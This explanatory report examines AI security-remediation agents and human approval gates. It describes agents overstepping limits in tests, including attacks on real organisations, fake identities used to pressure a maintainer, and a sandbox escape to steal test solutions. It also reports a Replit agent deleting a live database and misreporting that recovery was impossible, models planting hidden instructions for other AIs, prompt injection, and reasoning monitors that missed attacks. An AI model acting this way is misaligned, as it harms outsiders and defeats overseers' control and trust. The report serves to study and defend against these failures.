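In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

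No one had to approve what the agents did on the internet. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and the makers' filters against hacking were switched off. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. It also had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

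The target's own approval process stopped the worst attack when a maintainer read the proposed change and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. Requiring approval from AISI's testers would probably have stopped the attack too, since no tester would knowingly agree to deceive a stranger. A person could have reviewed each attempt to post or send something outside the simulated network, though not every step of 122 long runs. AISI has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

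In Anthropic's own tests, the missing barrier was one that everyone believed was there. The company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models broke into real organisations:

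| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

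Requiring approval for each attack might not have prevented these break-ins, because the approver would have made the same mistake. A tester who believed the network was sealed and saw the expected company name could easily have approved Opus 4.7's attack. Checking the connection before the test began would have been much more useful.

The malicious package is the closest of these cases to ordinary security work. One of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages automatically to look for malware. The package stole the company's credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Asking a person to approve each package would defeat the scanner's purpose. Running the packages in a sandbox that held no real credentials would have been safer.

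The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had not noticed them either until it searched its records in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. In a letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress later asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs.

OpenAI (2026) reports that its models broke out of a sandbox during a test in writing exploits. The sandbox was supposed to be isolated, and the models' only permitted connection was to an internal service that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions.

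Staff could have stopped the OpenAI test much earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the test but advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. OpenAI closed the route they had used and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but within a day agents had found another way out. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19. Having people decide whether to stop the test was not enough, because they didn't recognise how serious the activity was. A rule to stop the run after any unexplained activity outside the sandbox might have worked better.

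Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. In one case, it sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

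Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. A person asked to confirm the police tip would almost certainly have refused, and forms like this are rare enough that asking would add little work. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic instead took the broader step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A hospital could make any of these mistakes when it tests exploits on a copy of its patient portal. For instance, the copy's settings might still contain the address of the real laboratory system, so an agent attacking the copy would go on to attack that system. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such measure, an automatic monitor that blocks an attempt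 to escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found more sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### Written limits and real gates

A simpler safeguard is to tell the agent what it may not do, or that it must ask first. AISI's follow-up experiments suggest that this can fail even when the agent seems to understand the limit. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. Another program simulated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

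During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each indicating either that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test or that the model was on the real internet. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16.

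The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's summary. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 31%). The instruction clearly helped, but a hospital couldn't rely on a safeguard that fails this often. The result may overstate the problem, because operators would normally put such a rule in their own instructions, which a model might follow more reliably than a note in its summary.

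Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected its behaviour was being tested. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

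These results are a reason not to let a remediation agent decide when to ask for approval. The agent might describe the rule correctly in a demonstration and still break it during a difficult repair. With a real approval gate, the agent cannot get something it needs, such as the password for the live server, until a person approves.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also miss attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5's reasoning often included poorly supported claims that its targets were simulated. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack in the earlier Anthropic incident because this kind of reasoning made it look acceptable.

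### Changes that broke live systems

Agents have also damaged systems that the owners had asked them to work on. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. An enforced approval step would almost certainly have prevented the deletion, because Lemkin would have said no. The agent then reported that the data was impossible to restore, but Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and announcing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

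In another case, the approval gate existed but didn't apply. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS cost-tracking service in part of China when it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error rather than AI. It said that Kiro requires permission by default, but that the engineer involved had broader access than expected. User error and the agent's behavior may both have contributed, because an agent with an engineer's access can do anything the engineer can, and do it faster. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

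In the best-known failure of fast deployment, which involved no AI agent, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update on July 19, 2024, to Windows computers that ran its protection software. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million of them crashed. Hospitals, airlines and banks lost systems they depended on. CrowdStrike found that the computers crashed because the update made the software look for a 21st value when it had only 20. An automated checker should have caught this but missed it because of an error in the checker itself.

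CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction reliably, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the software itself, but this update was a separate kind, meant for responding quickly to new attacks, and CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once. Even carefully configured approval rules and rollout rings would not have protected a hospital from it.

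Human approval probably wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike crash. An administrator would have seen a routine update from a trusted supplier and had no reason to refuse it. A staged rollout would have helped far more. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged rollout for these updates and given customers more control over them.

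None of the AI agents in these cases was a product for fixing vulnerabilities. Eric Doerr of Tenable told TechNadu that security chiefs worry about an agent taking down a production database while trying to patch a system, but he did not say this had happened. Such failures may well go unreported, since neither the vendor nor the customer has much reason to publicise them. Qualys's rollback rate shows that some automatic patches go wrong, but not what happened in any of those cases.

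The Replit and Amazon cases are still relevant because a remediation agent with access to live systems could make the same mistakes. The CrowdStrike case shows that a supplier can bypass a customer's approval, so a hospital should ask which changes to a remediation product, including new models and detection rules, arrive without its consent.

### Text that gives an agent orders

A remediation agent has to read material that strangers wrote, including source code, bug reports and software packages. An attacker can hide instructions in this material for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Czarniak says a hidden comment might tell an agent to ignore a vulnerability or to send out secret settings from the machine where it runs. Czarniak advises treating even a company's own code as untrusted, partly because it usually includes packages from elsewhere.

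In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI ran its agents separately, but they could still influence one another through a public website. A company that runs several remediation agents could have the same problem if the agents all read and write the same tickets.

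In April 2026, Google published a security advisory for Gemini CLI, an agent that developers run from the command line. When earlier versions ran without a person present, they automatically trusted the folder they were working in and loaded settings from it. Skipping approval was dangerous in automated checks of code from outsiders, because an outsider could put settings for the agent in the proposed change. Google fixed this by making the unattended version require explicit trust, as the interactive version already did. The advisory doesn't establish that anyone used the weakness to attack a company.

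Approval of the final patch gives little protection against prompt injection. If a comment causes the agent to ignore a flaw in the thumbnail library, there will be no patch to approve, and the maintainers will see only a clean result. If the comment causes the agent to send out a password, the damage will happen while the agent is still reading. A reviewer might even approve a malicious patch, since the agent would also write the explanation that the reviewer reads.

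The better protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Czarniak recommends running it in an isolated container without special privileges and filtering out sensitive data before it reaches the model. The agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, and short-lived access to only the repository and branch it is working on. An attacker who took control of it could then damage no code outside that branch. Czarniak also warns that an unreviewed update can make a harmless plugin malicious. Before deploying an agent, companies are advised to have people test it by attacking it.

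### The danger of keeping proofs

Exploit validation produces a collection of working attacks, which someone has to keep for revalidation and an intruder could steal. The number of dangerous PoCs in storage depends on how quickly an organisation fixes its flaws. If it confirms λ new flaws a week and takes *W* weeks on average to fix each one, then in a steady state the number *N* of PoCs for unfixed flaws is

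*N* = λ × *W*

Suppose the hospital's system proves five flaws a week and the staff take ten weeks to fix each one. At any time, the hospital will be storing about 50 working attacks on its own systems. Cutting the average fix time to three weeks would reduce that to about 15. Validating flaws faster without fixing them faster would therefore make a leak more harmful. A PoC can also remain dangerous after the hospital fixes the flaw. For example, a PoC for the thumbnail library still works against every other organisation that hasn't installed the update.

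The break-in at Hugging Face shows that stored solutions can already attract an attacker. OpenAI's models went there to improve their score on a test in writing exploits by getting the solutions, which presumably included exploits or instructions for them. A criminal who reached a security company's store of unfixed flaws could use it to attack the affected software. Anthropic's backlog of more than 4,000 confirmed but unreported flaws would be an especially valuable target.

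PoCs can also leak through the companies that process them. Czarniak advises customers to get the model's provider to agree to keep no data, so that the vulnerabilities an agent discovers are never used to train an outside model. Requiring approval for fixes does not prevent leaks, so the hospital should restrict who can open the PoCs and keep them out of ordinary tickets. A ticket only needs to record that a test exists and whether it still succeeds.

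### How often such failures happen

Case reports can't establish a general failure rate, even when they include run counts. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's July review, which covered several models, found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%). These figures measure different behaviour under different conditions, and neither can predict how often a remediation agent would damage a hospital's servers. The models in these tests had instructions to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, whereas a remediation agent is supposed to repair things but may have passwords for live systems.

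The counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. Few users of remediation products could run such a search, and most probably don't keep such complete records.

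These failures are even harder to compare with the harm from waiting. A hospital whose computers crash after an automatic update can easily see the cause. If attackers instead break in through a flaw whose patch has been waiting a week for approval, the hospital will probably record an attack but may never record the delay as one of its causes. A collection of incident reports will therefore tend to make automatic action look worse than delay. A fair comparison would follow similar fixes on similar machines, with and without approval, and count both outages and break-ins.

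## Studies of how well people review fixes

An approval gate prevents harm only when the person behind it rejects a bad fix. Suppose that a share *w* of the proposed fixes is wrong, and that a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and never rejects a good one. The share of wrong fixes among those the reviewer approves is then

*w*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *wc*)

| Wrong before review | Reviewer catches 25% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
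|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 25% | 6% |
| 15% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.2% |

The top row is close to PVBench's result for AI-written patches that had passed the basic checks. A reviewer who caught half of the wrong patches would still approve one wrong patch for every three good ones. The bottom row is more like a supplier's tested updates, which contain few errors for even an excellent reviewer to catch.

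### How often reviewers notice a flaw

The most direct experiments are older than today's coding agents and tested whether reviewers spot flaws in ordinary code. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an online review task with 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

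Taken literally, "eight times" means that at most one in eight reviewers found the flaw without the reminder. If the figure refers to odds, as such figures often do, that share could be higher, since a rise from 30% to 77% also multiplies the odds by eight. Either way, many experienced developers missed a flaw they could have found. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, but many found it once the researchers told them one was there.

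Someone reviewing a security fix already knows that security matters, so these experiments probably understate how well that person would do. But knowing that a patch is a security fix also directs the reviewer's attention to the known flaw. A maintainer of the thumbnail library might carefully check that the malicious picture no longer causes a crash, but not whether the patch rejects large X-rays.

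Older field studies show that reviewers seldom discuss security. According to the summary in *SeRe* (2026), only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, were about security. A study of 3,126 open-source projects found fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were thorough, but the number of reviewers made little difference. If two reviewers each caught half of the bad fixes independently, together they would catch 75%. In practice, they probably miss many of the same ones, and each may rely on the other. The hospital would do better to give one competent reviewer enough time than to require a second signature.

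Judging whether a patch is correct is a different task from spotting a flaw in new code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches from repair tools, with five of them judging each patch independently. All five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. If every judgment was a yes or no, one or two reviewers disagreed with the rest on each remaining patch, so between 7.5% and 15% of all judgments went against the majority. Disagreement was fairly low, but the reviewers didn't maintain the programs, and five outsiders can all miss the same unwritten requirement. Students have done much worse with security patches. When 72 of them judged patches from older repair tools, they recognised only 43% of the wrong ones.

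### Whether reviewers trust machines too much

Experiments on AI-written code give mixed evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) found some prejudice against AI-written patches. They showed 79 students and 14 professionals two patches for each of four real flaws in Java programs. AI models had written both patches, but after the participants chose one, the researchers told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again.

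Participants dropped their chosen patch in 17% of cases when they believed an AI had written it, and in 6% when they believed a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals dropped theirs in 2 of 28 cases (7%) under either label, but that sample is far too small to show that professionals have no such bias. The researchers had checked that every patch was correct, so the experiment measures what people prefer and can't show how many errors they catch.

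In each round, the researchers asked simple questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method. Of the 119 people who agreed to the use of their answers, the researchers excluded 26 (22%) because they got most of these questions wrong. Some students may have rushed because they were taking part for bonus points, but an administrator with 40 approvals waiting may also rush.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues that did include incorrect changes. Each of the 385 developers accepted or rejected a code revision labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complexity may therefore be a greater danger than misplaced trust in AI. The eight patches in Iannone and colleagues'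 experiment each added between 17 and 75 lines, whereas the developers' own patches in CyberGym-E2E typically changed seven. The programs and languages differ, but a team could reasonably ask an agent for the smallest patch that removes the cause of the vulnerability.

Other studies suggest that AI help can make people overconfident. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. In a laboratory study of 28 students, Tang and colleagues found that telling people a language model had written the code made them check some things more carefully and improved some of their results. Both samples are small, and the participants were writing or repairing code rather than approving somebody else's patch, but labelling AI-written fixes takes almost no effort.

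*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, only 25% of whom reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all (99%) had at some point accepted AI code in which a subtle bug later appeared. Respondents who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more such bugs (a correlation of 0.66). This doesn't prove that careless reading led to the bugs, because people who remember accepting buggy code may judge their own habits more harshly.

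More experienced respondents read somewhat more carefully, but the correlation was weak, at 0.27. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed developers working with AI assistants. Their generation, which ranged from those trained before AI tools to those who had always used them, didn't reliably predict how well they handled security. A hospital therefore can't assume that its longest-serving engineer is its best reviewer.

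One possible remedy is to make approval more demanding. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) discusses "cognitive forcing functions", which require developers to evaluate a suggestion and justify their decision before accepting it. Xint refuses to offer a pull-request button for a similar reason. A second AI could also comment on the patch, but a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) showed little benefit. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or finish sooner. The reviews had led them to focus on the issues the AI raised.

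### Twice as many changes to review

Reviewers also face far more proposals than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it within ten months.

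| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written comment from a person and 61 did not. By April 2026, there were 310 for every earlier 100, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 did not. People were therefore doing more substantive reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that went without it had quadrupled.

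Much of the extra human review consisted of silent approvals. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so these counts don't prove that reviewers had stopped looking. However, the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and it is unlikely that every reviewer read more and larger changes with the same care.

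Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the existing review comments. Some maintainers may have read the changes without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories related to AI development, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

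Security changes seem to get more attention than others. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), security-related pull requests from agents waited a median of 3.92 hours for review, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones also drew more than twice as many comments and were less likely to be merged. This is a reassuring sign that reviewers are cautious, though a longer wait can also mean that nobody felt qualified to decide.

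### Why few reversions prove little

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the 7 or 14 days after one of their AI-written changes. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a change that breaks the product for customers tends to be reversed or fixed quickly.

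Missed security flaws are much harder to detect this way. A program with a missing permission check works normally for honest users, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change until a researcher or an attacker finds the hole, perhaps years later. Even then, developers usually write a new fix on top of the old code. They have a particular reason not to reverse an incomplete security patch, because reversing it would let the original exploit work again.

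Suppose that, out of 10,000 merged changes, developers reverse 200 for ordinary reasons. Another 100 contain a security flaw, and developers find and reverse five of these during the study. The reversion rate is 2.05%. If reviewers become careless and the number of security flaws doubles, the rate rises only to 2.10%, which nobody would notice among normal monthly variation.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reversions rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reversions per developer were about 1.4 times as high as before, but pull requests overall were 1.8 times as high. He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions and quick follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and harm to maintainability. A better measure would come from having security specialists audit a random sample of approved changes, including those nobody has complained about.

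### Judging a patch and writing one

1Password argues that confirming a patch "is itself a nontrivial task". In its FLAWED tests, each attempt to write and validate a patch cost an average of $2.11 or $2.81, depending on the model. That excludes confirming that the patch closes the whole flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour. At $100 an hour, half an hour of an engineer's time for this would cost about 20 times as much as the patch. Mierczuk and colleagues want skilled engineers who know the codebase to do this work, and Keith Hoodlet, a co-author, told eSecurityPlanet that expert human review "remains essential".

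A stronger form of the argument is that judging a complex patch takes about as much understanding as writing one. In the case of the mruby flaw, for example, the agent's added check looks sensible until a reviewer traces the mistake back to the compiler, and a reviewer who has done that could have corrected it there. If most patches were like this, experts would save little time by reviewing patches instead of writing them.

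But reviewers can test a patch instead of reasoning everything out. New crashing inputs would have shown that the mruby patch was flawed without anyone having to understand the compiler. In its comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended verifying patches mainly by running them rather than reading them, with experts in the program as the final reviewers for now. This seems the better division of labour, because tests can reject many bad patches with little effort, which leaves people more time for questions such as whether the hospital needs the feature that a patch disables.

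Another reply to 1Password is that people write bad fixes too. Besides the Linux maintainers' faulty first fix, flyingpenguin cites the maintainers of the web server freenginx, who replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own. Their patch had a flaw that let a client crash the server. flyingpenguin scores human programmers at "zero for two", but two cases are far too few to establish a rate.

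The six official fixes in FLAWED are a slightly fairer sample. At least one of them, the Linux fix, was faulty. That is a rate of 17%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 64%. CyberGym covers more flaws but searched less completely for faulty fixes. Agents in that study exposed 18 incomplete official patches in work based on 1,507 known flaws. Even if all 18 belonged to that set, they would make up only 1.2% of it, but the agents found them while attempting a different task, and nobody audited the rest. The true error rate for human security patches could therefore be well below the 15% to 45% found for AI-written ones, or within that range.

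The missing baseline matters more for deciding who should write the patch than for deciding whether someone should check it. If people and agents both got 30% of difficult fixes wrong, the hospital would have good reason to use whichever costs less, and equally good reason to review the patches.

### What reviewers want to see

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests from people and from AI. Most (61%) said they require more evidence for AI-written ones. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For AI-written code, respondents were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more willing to accept their own reasoning through the critical cases (55%, compared with 29% for human-written code). Unclear ownership was also a more common reason to pause a review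 of AI-written code.

The survey responses describe what people believe they do. They seem inconsistent with the rise in silent approvals at the company with the doubling target, although the two groups are different and reviewers under pressure may be unable to apply their own standards. The survey also doesn't establish which fixes organisations would accept without human review. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually did this for some pull requests, using AI review and automatic approval.

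A reviewer who sees only the changed lines has to work out what was wrong and how an attacker would use it. With a PoC and test results, the reviewer can see that the known attack fails and the normal functions still work. A stated cause shows the reviewer where to look and can be checked against the patch. For the thumbnail library, if the report blames a missing size check but the patch only catches the crash afterwards, the patch doesn't fix the reported cause.

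*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners strongly preferred AI-written bug fixes that came with a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. These tests increased reviewers' confidence, but the paper doesn't measure whether their decisions improved. The added confidence would be harmful if a patch blocked only the one input used in the test.

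Test results may even distract reviewers from security. Iannone and colleagues told every participant that both patches had passed the relevant tests. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their reasons for choosing a patch, compared with 49% for students, and mentioned good coding practice more often than students did. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because of the tests. This is plausible but untested, because the study had no group without test results. Most participants also said that readability and comments had influenced them, and an agent can write clear comments for a wrong patch as easily as for a right one.

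A stated cause carries a similar risk. In the FLAWED tests, a wrong explanation roughly halved the models' rate of clean fixes. Mierczuk and colleagues think developers would have a good chance of noticing such a mistake, but they didn't test this. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that the quality of the accompanying message didn't appear to affect whether maintainers accepted a security fix or how quickly they reviewed it. Maintainers may be judging the code itself, or they may be approving fixes without reading the explanation.

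None of these studies compared how many errors reviewers caught in the same set of good and bad security patches with and without a PoC, test results or a stated cause. Such an experiment needn't be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of bad patches caught, it would need about 170 independent judgments of bad patches in each group, or 340 in total. Iannone and colleagues collected 372 choices from 93 people, though several judgments from one person provide somewhat less information than the same number from different people.
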